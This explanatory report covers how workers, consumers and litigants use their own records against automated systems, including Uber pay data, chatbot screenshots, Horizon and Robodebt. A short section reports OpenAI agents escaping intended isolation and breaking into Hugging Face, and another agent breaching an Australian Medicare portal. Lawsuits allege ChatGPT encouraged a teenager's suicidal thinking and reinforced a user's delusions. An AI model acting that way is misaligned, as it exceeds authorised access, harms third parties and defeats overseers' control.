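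Part of this rise may be inflation. The researchers say they adjusted hourly pay for inflation but don't mention adjusting the surplus. UK retail prices rose by more than a quarter between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second. If £8.47 and £11.70 aren't adjusted for inflation, the real increase was much smaller than 38%. Inflation doesn't affect the change in the distribution of shares, because each share is a percentage of a fare.

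Uber's own weekly averages also differ from the pool's because Uber calculates its cut differently, deducting passenger discounts and third-party fees. Suppose the full price of a trip is £20, the passenger has a £3 discount and the driver gets £14. The researchers would put Uber's cut at £6, while Uber would put it at £3. Anyone comparing a pool with a company's published average first has to find out how the company calculates it.

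#### The same drivers over time

An average can also hide a fall in pay when the group changes. If two drivers on £20 an hour drop to £18 and a newcomer joins on £24, the average is still £20. The researchers avoided this by following the 114 drivers who had data for every month from a year before dynamic pricing to a year after. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. These figures are apparently not adjusted for inflation, so the real fall was probably larger.

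The drivers who gained had similar hours and experience to those who lost. They accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, and their shares clustered slightly more tightly around 76%. One driver in this group could truthfully have reported a pay cut and another a pay rise, but neither account would have described the system as a whole.

The researchers also tested whether drivers could still predict what a trip would pay. They trained a model on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each, such as distance and time of day, and tested it on the next year's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and scores have no lower limit. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022. One trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, the year dynamic pricing began, and one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. The new prices followed a pattern, but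 it could not be learned from the old ones. The −54 may overstate the change in pricing, because a model also fails when the meaning of an input column changes.

#### The missing year

The "original fare" column in Uber's export did change its meaning. In February 2022 it stopped matching what passengers had paid, and the commission charges disappeared from the payments table. The change could have had an ordinary cause, because Uber was then changing its terms to comply in part with the Supreme Court's ruling. Passengers would pay Uber directly, and the company said a service fee no longer suited this arrangement. A year later, as dynamic pricing began, the column went back to showing the passenger's fare, which drivers and passengers confirmed.

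An analyst who trusted the column's name would have calculated the wrong cut for every trip that year. Binns and colleagues left the year out of that calculation, so they have no figures for Uber's cut in the 12 months before dynamic pricing. Their comparison for the surplus has to start from 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted demand.

The gap also makes it harder to settle when Uber changed how it pays UK drivers. The researchers date dynamic pricing to February 2023, when Uber announced it in London. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page that recruits drivers for a lawsuit, says variable commission began in the UK in 2022. If the change did begin that year, the exports can't show it. Drivers' weekly earnings reports included passenger fares until dynamic pricing began, so drivers who saved their 2022 reports might be able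 to fill part of the gap.

#### Limits of the study

The 258 drivers are about one in 390 of the roughly 100,000 who drive for Uber in the UK, and all of them had joined a scheme run by an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices. The pool was somewhat younger than the private hire workforce as a whole but had a similar share of men. The main worry is that drivers with a grievance are more likely to join, and comparing age and sex doesn't test for that.

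Suppose only half of Uber's long-serving drivers had lost out. For the group to contain 93 losers and 21 winners, losers would have had to be nearly four and a half times as likely as winners to end up in it. That is possible, given how the drivers came to join. There is also a bias in the other direction, because drivers who quit after a few bad months don't have two full years of records and so are left out of the comparison.

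The study also can't show what caused hourly pay to fall. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and drivers complained that Uber was recruiting too many newcomers. More drivers would mean longer waits between trips even under the old prices. The evidence on Uber's cut is stronger, because dynamic pricing directly causes the cut to vary from trip to trip.

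In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), an Uber spokesperson said the company did not recognise the figures and that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same period a year before. That total can grow while hourly pay falls, if more people drive or each drives for longer. The spokesperson did not identify an error in the trips or the matching, although Uber holds full data on all its UK drivers.

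In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective claim in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the organisation commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses using UK and Dutch driver data. Oxera found that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and that their hourly pay had fallen by £3.44 in real terms. Affected Dutch drivers had lost €7,500 a year since 2022. The UK hourly figure is close to the £3.14 fall in the Oxford study. But the claimant paid for Oxera's work, the two data pools may share drivers, and the periods differ, so the agreement is weaker support than a separate study would be. *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (MLex, 2026) reports that Uber has categorically rejected the allegations.

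### Screenshots, FairFare and a Colorado law

Most American workers have no general right of access to their data, so organisers there have had to collect it in other ways. An early example is the Shipt Calculator, which Dana Calacci and Alex Pentland described in 2022. Shipt, Target's grocery delivery company, had replaced a flat fee plus a percentage of the order with an unpublished formula, which may have been ordinary code rather than AI. Workers texted screenshots of their pay to an automated number, and software read the figures and sent back a comparison with the old formula. Roughly four in ten were being paid less than under the old one. Binns and colleagues, who modelled parts of their own study on the tool, note that Shipt's change also affected some workers very differently from others.

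Collecting screenshots takes a lot of work. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues worked with a union in Colorado to build a tool that automates the job (*FairFare*, 2025). The union had backed a ride-hailing transparency bill that failed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data.

The researchers first planned to put a sign with a QR code in each car so passengers could enter what they had paid. Drivers pointed out that a passenger might complain and the platform might then close the driver's account. FairFare instead uses Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves payroll data. A driver logs in to their Uber account through Argyle, which copies the driver's whole history and updates it daily. To check the data, one researcher drove for Uber while another booked rides, and the figures from Argyle matched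 what both had seen in the app. Lyft's data didn't include what passengers paid, so the tool covers only Uber.

The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed records of 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. Uber's cut averaged 30% of the fare before tips. It peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and had fallen to about 24% in 2024. Before seeing their own results, drivers estimated that Uber took 55%. The actual figure for them was 33%, and they thought 21% would be fair.

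The researchers removed rides on which Uber lost money, which raises its average cut, whereas the Oxford team's figures include such rides. The 30% figure also appears to be an average of the percentages on each ride. Dividing the average fee by the average fare without tips gives about 34%, which is closer to Uber's share of total fares.

Colorado passed a transparency law in 2024. Since February 2025 the apps have had to show drivers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Organisers told Calacci and colleagues that the data had prepared them for negotiations and influenced the wording of the bill, but the researchers could not trace any particular phrase to their data. Their evidence comes from an interview with two union officials, who may not have wanted to criticise the research team, and one of the researchers also worked part-time for the union.

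The organisers found extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber had kept 80% or more, more persuasive than averages. When the data did not support members' accounts, as with the 55% estimate, they looked for other data that did. A legislator who hears about an 80% ride should therefore ask how many rides were like it, which can be worked out from the pooled records. Drivers in Colorado no longer need a pool to work out the cut on their own trips, but they still need one to compare their pay with other drivers'.

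### Shoppers, viewers and staged tests

Consumers can pool records too, and a staged test is often the simplest way to do this for prices. In December 2025 Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, published a test of the grocery delivery app Instacart. They recruited 437 volunteers in four American cities to put the same goods from the same shop into their baskets at the same time and record the prices. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and some had five. The gap between the highest and lowest price for an item averaged 13% and reached 23%. In one Washington shop, a carton of eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79.

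No shopper could have found this alone. Someone who sees eggs at $4.79 has no reason to think others see a different price, and if the price is different the next day, that may be an ordinary change. The volunteers shopped at the same moment, so ordinary price changes could not explain the differences.

The test showed that prices differed between people, but not why. Instacart said that retailers were running short, randomised experiments and that it didn't use personal data to set the prices. The experiments ran on pricing software that Instacart had marketed as AI, though showing shoppers random prices doesn't require AI. The groups estimated that the differences could amount to about $1,200 a year for a family of four. If the prices really were random, a family would pay the high price on some items and the low price on others, and most of the difference would even out.

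Thirteen days after publication, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests. By then Reuters had reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating the company's pricing tool. The volunteers' evidence started the public dispute, but it is hard to say how much of the decision was due to that evidence and how much to the prospect of regulatory action.

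Earlier counter-audits of social media used browser extensions and similar software. In its Citizen Browser project, which began in 2020, the news organisation The Markup paid a panel of Americans to install a program that captured their Facebook feeds. The panel's data showed that Facebook was still recommending political groups after telling Congress it would stop. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, relied on unpaid volunteers, who used an extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Its 2021 study found that YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. That figure doesn't measure how often YouTube recommends bad videos, because volunteers did not report the videos they were happy with. Some projects ended after platforms threatened their organisers.

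### Weak points of a pool

Volunteer bias matters more for some claims than others. The Instacart volunteers were not typical shoppers, but one genuine set of simultaneous screenshots would be enough to prove that the same eggs had five prices. Bias does far more damage to claims about how common something is or how large the average loss is. Adjusting for age or location helps only if the people who join are otherwise like those who don't. Organisers can reduce the bias by recruiting from a random list, which usually only the platform or a regulator has, or by asking everyone at a taxi rank instead of everyone on a campaign's mailing list.

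People can also add false records to a pool (known as *poisoning* it). A member might exaggerate to help the cause, or someone hired by the platform might plant forgeries to discredit the results later. Suppose 50 drivers report cuts that average 25%, and someone adds five forged accounts with a cut of 60%. The mean rises to about 28%. The median moves much less, so it is a safer headline figure. Claims about total money lost are easier to distort because they add up every record.

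The best protection against faked records is to get them directly from the platform. Worker Info Exchange receives Uber's replies directly, and FairFare copies the data from the platform, so a driver would have to fake an entire account to cheat. Screenshots need checking one by one. Organisers can ask randomly chosen contributors to open the same trip in the app during a video call or to show the matching bank payment. They can also compare overlapping records, since a genuine trip may appear on a passenger's receipt.

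The platform could also send altered files to drivers it knows to be in a dispute, so organisers need some members to keep their own screenshots and compare them with the export. The organisers might also drop inconvenient records after seeing the results. To show that they haven't, they can compute one Merkle root over all the submissions and have it timestamped before the analysis begins. A later reader can then check that the pool is the one the organisers started with, but not that they admitted every driver who applied.

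Letting outsiders rerun the analysis makes a pool's findings more convincing but puts its members at risk, because trip records show where people live and work, and when. Binns and colleagues published code and data for their study. Before the researchers received the files, the team's software removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a hash, which the driver or Worker Info Exchange could still match to the person. Uber knows every driver's ID, so it could probably match the hashes too, unless they include a secret. Because Uber also holds the same trips, it might recognise a driver from a few journey times if the published records are detailed enough.

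FairFare stores names separately from trips, limits each driver to their own records and deletes a driver's data on request. Calacci and colleagues still warn that a platform could use a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, to find out who took part. They also have to trust Argyle not to sell access to the data, and plan to replace it with a system they build themselves. Union organisers told them that some drivers were too wary to join, which makes the pool smaller and probably less typical. Published averages can also expose drivers' earnings. If a pool has only two drivers in a town and publishes their average, each can work out what the other earned.

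Format changes threaten any long-running pool, as the missing year in Uber's export shows. Organisers can catch them by repeating FairFare's test every few months, in which one member books a ride from another and both compare their screens with the export. They should also keep every old export, because comparing it with a newer one can show which column changed.

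## Cases in which outsiders' records contradicted the deployer

Pooled records can show how a system treats a large group, but a lawsuit over one crash or refund depends on evidence about a single event. Outsiders have won such disputes using a computer from a wrecked car or a screenshot of a chat window, and have lost others despite keeping careful paperwork. In some cases the deployer's own software created the decisive record, and the outsiders won because a copy existed outside the company's control.

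### The crash data Tesla said it lacked

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, switched on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective. Neither victim had been using the car, so they had no account from which to download records.

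According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), a Tesla normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot after a crash and sends it to the company. Tesla's system unpacks the file, spreads the contents across its servers and indexes them, so staff can search them by the ID of the trip or of the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla can use this data to make a video of what the car's software detected and did.

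The plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla said it had found footage from the forward camera and some logs, but no snapshot under either ID, and concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla said it had no log data beyond what it had already handed over.

The Florida Highway Patrol still had two of the car's control units, which the plaintiffs obtained in August 2024. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that the plaintiffs asked a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, to read them. The car had marked its own copy of the snapshot for deletion soon after Tesla confirmed receipt, which is standard practice, but the file was still recoverable. Tesla proposed switching the Autopilot unit on to examine it. The hacker objected that this could start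 a software update and destroy the evidence, and worked instead from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the unit's contents. Within minutes, the hacker found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

Nobody seems to have disputed the integrity of the recovered file. It established what the car had detected, but the two sides still disagreed about who was to blame. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the file was "an amazingly helpful piece of information", because it showed that McGee had time to react. In the video the plaintiffs' side made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs stressed that the software had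 seen the obstacles, planned a path through them and given no warning that the road was ending.

Recovering the data let the plaintiffs prove that Tesla's statement was wrong, but it didn't settle why Tesla had failed to find the data. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding it. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from an Autopilot engineer that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Judge Beth Bloom ruled in April 2025, before the trial, that there was not enough evidence of intent. She described the failure as negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs for recovering and testing the data.

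In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. CarComplaints.com's *Benavides v. Tesla* breaks down the $242.57 million award into $42.57 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the snapshot. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified only about its handling of the data. It also said Bloom had ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs' lawyers use it in their closing argument as a sign of guilt. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Both sides therefore believed that the missing data had influenced the jury, though Tesla had a reason to say so, since it was asking for a new trial. Tesla's handling of the evidence may have influenced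 the jurors' decision to punish it as much as the evidence itself did.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also asked the court in July to overturn the verdict, and its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

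The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls on crash data, and that the same extraction would fail after a similar crash today.

### A screenshot of a chatbot's advice

Jake Moffatt's evidence against Air Canada required no expert. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights at the ordinary price and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

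In February 2023, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline never disputed that the screenshot was genuine. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers, and that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers rejected both arguments and found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

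Moffatt's screenshot mattered because, once Air Canada had corrected the chatbot, nobody could have got the same answer by asking again. The only other evidence would have been whatever logs the airline kept.

Another part of the claim succeeded with no recording or note in evidence. Moffatt said an Air Canada employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way by phone. Rivers accepted the figure because the airline was best placed to show the real fare and had offered nothing, and inferred that it would have produced a different fare if it had one. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract without supplying a copy, and lost that point too.

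The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. With so little money at stake, Air Canada sent an employee to represent it and submitted little evidence. The tribunal can also accept material that an ordinary court would exclude. A company facing thousands of similar claims would have more reason to question whether a customer had edited a screenshot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case does not establish whether it was AI in the modern sense.

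### Paper against the Post Office's computer

Horizon was ordinary accounting software that Fujitsu supplied and the United Kingdom's Post Office introduced from 1999. It recorded sales and payments at branches, most of which were run by self-employed sub-postmasters. If Horizon showed that a branch should hold more cash than it did, the Post Office usually required the sub-postmaster to pay the difference. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

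Many sub-postmasters had their own papers, such as cash counts, customers' slips and terminal printouts. These could expose an error when they covered the same transaction as an entry in Horizon. In late 2000 Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, found a shortfall of more than £6,000 and used the printouts to trace most of it to entries that the system had counted twice. In 2015 Horizon recorded a single £8,000 delivery of cash to a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, four times, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. A branch in that position could show that it had received only one delivery, but it could not discover how often the same thing happened elsewhere. When Fujitsu searched its own records, it found more than a hundred similar duplicates.

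Paper records were much weaker evidence against a Horizon entry that matched no real transaction. Suppose Horizon recorded a £2,000 deposit that no customer had made. The sub-postmaster would have no slip for it, but the Post Office could reply that the slip was lost or that the sub-postmaster had destroyed it and kept the money. Whether the entry was false or the sub-postmaster had stolen the money, the slip would be missing and a careful cash count would show £2,000 less than Horizon expected, so better paperwork could not show which had happened.

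The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £25,000. Castleton, who had no lawyer at the trial, argued that the losses existed only in Horizon, the Post Office's computer system. Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, and so had to prove them wrong. In 2007 the High Court judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton was ordered to pay more than £300,000 for the Post Office's costs and went bankrupt as a result. In criminal trials, courts also started by presuming that computers work correctly.

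Records from inside the system eventually defeated the Post Office's case. In *Bates v Post Office*, a group action by 555 people, the claimants' lawyers obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors and thousands of its fault reports, some of them late and after resistance from the Post Office. A former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, testified about what staff could do remotely. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. Sub-postmasters' own records could not have shown this, because an inserted transaction could look as if it came from the branch.

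The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more. The sub-postmasters' papers gave Bates and others reason to believe that the fault lay in the system, and the fault reports were more convincing alongside branches' complaints from the same period. But nearly twenty years passed between Bates's first duplicated entries and the judgment.

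### Payslips from years before

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, more openly put the burden of keeping records on the people affected. From 2015 to 2019, its Robodebt scheme used an automated rule, not AI, to recover what the agency said were overpaid benefits. A program compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain the difference, the program averaged the annual income over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

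A person might have no work from July to December, truthfully report this, and then earn A$26,000 between January and June. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 for every fortnight of the Australian tax year, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The agency would then conclude that it had overpaid them from July to December.

Payslips could disprove a debt, but Centrelink wanted them for work done up to five or six years earlier, and its own website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or did not answer former staff. Centrelink had the legal power to request pay records from employers itself, but the scheme saved money by leaving this to the people who received its letters. The problem was usually a missing payslip rather than a forged or altered one, and the software confirmed the debt if no payslip was provided.

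The agency billed Deanna Amato for A$2,754, and she took the government to court. After the case began, the agency obtained her pay records and found that the real overpayment was A$1.48. By then it had taken a tax refund of more than A$1,700 towards the debt. In November 2019 the government accepted in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish the debt. It later agreed to refund or cancel most such debts, and a court put the total it had unlawfully claimed from some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion.

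The records in Amato's case showed the error clearly, but the legal argument did more for everyone else. Once the government had to prove a debt, people no longer owed money because they lacked payslips. Until then, most Robodebt recipients had been in the same position as Castleton, who had needed to prove a computer wrong. Changing who bears the burden of proof can help people who never kept a record, unlike a campaign for better personal records.

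### Chat histories after a death

Chatbots usually keep conversations where users can reread them, so families have been able to find evidence without asking the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which came to more than 3,000 pages when they printed them. They sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

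These chats are closer to a copy obtained from the company than to a record the family kept, since OpenAI's system stored them and displayed them on the phone. The family could find them because Adam had not deleted them and OpenAI had not closed the account. If either had happened, his parents would have needed OpenAI or a court to supply the chats, and might not have known they existed.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused the teenager's death. It did not call the chats fake, but accused the family's lawyers of quoting them selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports the company's statement that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT about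 suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

The objection is a serious one even for people who side with the family, because a genuine passage can mislead without the passages around it. Someone who read only the exchanges in the complaint might think that ChatGPT never suggested getting help. But OpenAI's figure of 100 directions to seek help is also selective. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, so 100 directions would be about one for every 13 mentions. The two counts measure different things, and neither shows what the chatbot wrote when he was most at risk or what happened after it told him to seek help. Both sides apparently have the same conversation, so the court can read all of it. If the family had held only a few screenshots, it could not have answered a claim that the rest of the conversation gave a different picture.

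In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened Soelberg's delusions, including the belief that his mother was conspiring against him. The estate also alleges that OpenAI withheld the full logs. Its complaint relies on videos Soelberg had posted online, in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT.

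Adams was a third party to those conversations and had no account that her estate could open. Soelberg published the videos before the deaths on platforms that dated the posts, so nobody could plausibly accuse the estate of having made them for the lawsuit, as someone might with private screenshots. But Soelberg chose what to film, and because he believed in a conspiracy, he probably chose replies that supported it. The videos could therefore exaggerate how often ChatGPT agreed with him. They could also omit the worst exchanges, including any from the last days that he did not film. OpenAI could settle the question by producing the logs. Until it does, the estate can reasonably argue that OpenAI should not benefit from gaps in the videos that its own logs could fill.

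### Twenty million conversations

News publishers suing OpenAI over copyright had good records of their own but still needed the company's. When *The New York Times* sued in December 2023, it submitted about a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles, which it had obtained by prompting the model. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used deceptive prompts. The examples could show that the model was able to reproduce articles, but only OpenAI's logs of users' conversations could show how often it had done so for ordinary users.

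eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) sets out how the two sides arrived at a sample. The publishers asked for 120 million logs covering two years. OpenAI offered 20 million, saying that a smaller sample would be easier to strip of identifying details and still good enough for statistics, and the publishers accepted. After it had finished most of that work, OpenAI declined to hand over the full sample and suggested keyword searches instead. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million on 7 November 2025. On 2 December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

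OpenAI's main objection was its users' privacy, and it said that 99.99% of the transcripts had nothing to do with the case. Wang noted that the company had removed identifying details, that a protective order already covered the data and that only the publishers' lawyers could see it. The 99.99% figure also helps the publishers in one respect, because if it were exactly right, the sample would still contain 2,000 relevant conversations. OpenAI keeps "tens of billions" of consumer logs, so the same rate across even 20 billion would give two million. The publishers could not have calculated this rate from a keyword search, which would have left out the irrelevant conversations and required them to guess the words in advance.

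The publishers also alleged that evidence was disappearing because OpenAI had continued to delete conversations after they sued. In May 2025 Wang ordered it to keep logs that it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI objected that it deleted conversations to honour users' requests and comply with privacy law. The order could preserve chats that users had deleted for good reasons, even though those users had no part in the lawsuit. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

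In a smaller incident in November 2024, the publishers' lawyers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their saved search results. OpenAI had let the lawyers examine its training data on machines that it controlled, and the results were stored there. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI denied that any files were lost and blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested.

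### Intrusions that the victims did not document

In two incidents in 2026, AI systems affected organisations that had not deployed them, and the public knows what happened mainly from the deployer's side. One was in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. An August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. It also drew conclusions about the agents' motives. Hugging Face's server logs might show that someone had broken in, but the agents' messages and reasoning would be in records from OpenAI's test. METR interpreted those records independently but had not made them.

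In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Information Age* reported in November that nobody told the government until September. The delay suggests that OpenAI's records, not the portal's, revealed the breach. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. Had they been serious, the people whose data the portal holds would have lost about three months in which to protect themselves, and no records of their own would have warned them. They depended on the deployer noticing the breach and choosing to report it, or on the portal's operator keeping logs good enough to catch it.

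### Judging from known successes

All these cases are known because they ended in a lawsuit, a public inquiry or a news story, so they are a poor sample of disputes between people and automated systems. Suppose a company's chatbot misleads 10,000 customers in a year. A hundred of them keep a screenshot, ten of those bring a claim, and one claim reaches the newspapers. The customer in the news had a screenshot, but readers can't tell how much it helped, because they don't learn what happened to the other nine claims or how many of the 9,900 customers without a screenshot got a refund simply by asking.

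Successful uses of outsiders' records can also go unpublished when a company settles. Air Canada admitted its mistake three days after receiving the screenshot, and if it had paid then, the case would have left no public trace. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla had settled at least four other lawsuits over its driver-assistance software before trial, and that Angulo and the Benavides family turned down a confidential settlement. If they had accepted, few people would know that the company had the missing data. The published cases don't show whether the hidden successes outnumber the hidden failures.

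The cases can still disprove a general claim. Tesla said it did not have a record that it did have, so a deployer's denial does not guarantee that no record exists, although the judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose. The cases can also show how a record helped in a particular dispute, but they can't supply a success rate or show that Moffatt would have lost without the screenshot. Horizon and Robodebt come closer to supplying a rate, since both involved large groups of people, many of whom had papers or could have had them. In both, individual records mostly failed for years. But these two aren't a representative sample either, because they became famous for going so badly wrong.

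A better estimate would cover all disputes of one kind, including those that failed. The tribunal that heard Moffatt's claim publishes its decisions, so a researcher could collect every case about a disputed statement and compare the outcomes of claims with and without a saved copy. This would still miss people who never filed a claim. People with good records may also have stronger cases, just as the Uber drivers who joined a campaigning group's data pool may have had worse pay.

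| Case | Record the outsiders had | Who made it | Did the deployer dispute its integrity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Crash snapshot from the car | Tesla's software | No, it had the same data |
| Air Canada | Screenshot of the chatbot's answer | The customer | No |
| Horizon | Printouts, slips and cash counts | The terminal, customers and sub-postmasters | It mainly disputed what they meant |
| Robodebt | Payslips, if they had any | Employers | Seldom, because the usual problem was that they were missing |
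| Raine | Chat history on the phone | ChatGPT and the user | No, it objected to selective quotation |
| Adams | Videos of chats | The user | Not in its first public response |
| Publishers | Their own tests of the model | The publishers and ChatGPT | It objected to how they had prompted the model |

As far as is publicly known, none of the outsiders had made their records tamper-evident. The Adams videos come closest, because a public platform dated them. The cases provide little direct support for hashing or timestamping personal records, because the deployers mostly accepted the material as genuine and disputed its meaning, its context or their liability. That may be typical, or it may be another selection effect. If a company had denied a screenshot and the customer could not prove it genuine, the case would probably have ended there and not appeared on this list.

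The clearest use of tamper-evident records was on the deployer's side, in Horizon. Fujitsu's witnesses told courts that the company sealed its audit files with checksums, which work much like hashes, and looked for gaps in transaction numbers. These checks could not catch errors that a bug had introduced, or entries that a Fujitsu engineer had inserted, before Fujitsu stored the data.

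## Whether such records are lawful and accepted as proof

An Uber driver who secretly records a call with the company's support line acts lawfully in New York but may commit a crime in California. Whether a court will accept the recording is a separate question. Some European courts have accepted recordings made unlawfully, and a lawful record such as a screenshot may still not be convincing.

### Recording a conversation

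US federal law lets people record a call they take part in without telling anyone else, unless they do it to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Most states have the same rule, called *one-party consent*. About a dozen, including California, Florida and Washington, require *all-party consent* for at least some conversations. Someone who secretly records a confidential call in California risks prosecution and damages of $5,000 or more, and usually can't use the recording in a civil case. In January 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an Oregon law that, in most cases, requires anyone recording a face-to-face conversation to say so. If the people on a call are in different states, the stricter law may apply.

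The driver can avoid most of this by announcing the recording at the start of the call. Many companies announce that they record calls, which makes it hard for them to claim that a call was confidential. The statutes predate AI voice agents, and a court may treat the company behind the agent as the other party to the call, with a right to object to being recorded.

Saving a written chat seldom raises the legal problems that recording a phone call can. Both sides know that the exchange leaves a written record, and a customer who saves their own copy isn't eavesdropping. Someone who can choose between phoning a company and using its chat gets a better record from the chat, with less legal risk.

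In the UK, people may record their own conversations for their own use. Germany punishes secretly recording another person's private words with up to three years in prison. The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household" activity, but this probably doesn't cover a driver who films passengers for work. The driver would then need a legitimate reason to film, a notice in the car and a limit on how long they keep the footage.

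Courts may accept a recording as evidence even if it was made unlawfully. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a driver use dashcam footage of a collision, although the camera had filmed continuously in breach of data protection law. France's highest court for civil cases decided in December 2023 that judges may consider unfairly obtained evidence if the party can't prove the case without it and the intrusion is proportionate. The person who made the recording may still face a penalty.

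### Phones and secrets at work

An employer might ban recording, or ban phones from the workplace. American labour law protects employees who act together to improve their conditions, which can include photographing a hazard or recording a manager. Under a test the National Labor Relations Board adopted in 2023, a rule that could reasonably discourage such activity is unlawful unless the employer shows a substantial interest that a narrower rule would not serve. The board also changed its test in 2017, after political control of the board changed, so its latest decisions are worth checking. This protection doesn't cover independent contractors, and Uber classifies its American drivers as contractors.

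British employment tribunals usually look at why a worker made a recording. In *Phoenix House v Stockman* (2019) the appeal tribunal held that secretly recording a meeting is not always gross misconduct. An employee who wants to trap a manager is in a worse position than one who fears the employer will misrepresent the meeting. A worker who can't bring a phone into a warehouse can still write down times and instructions straight after the shift.

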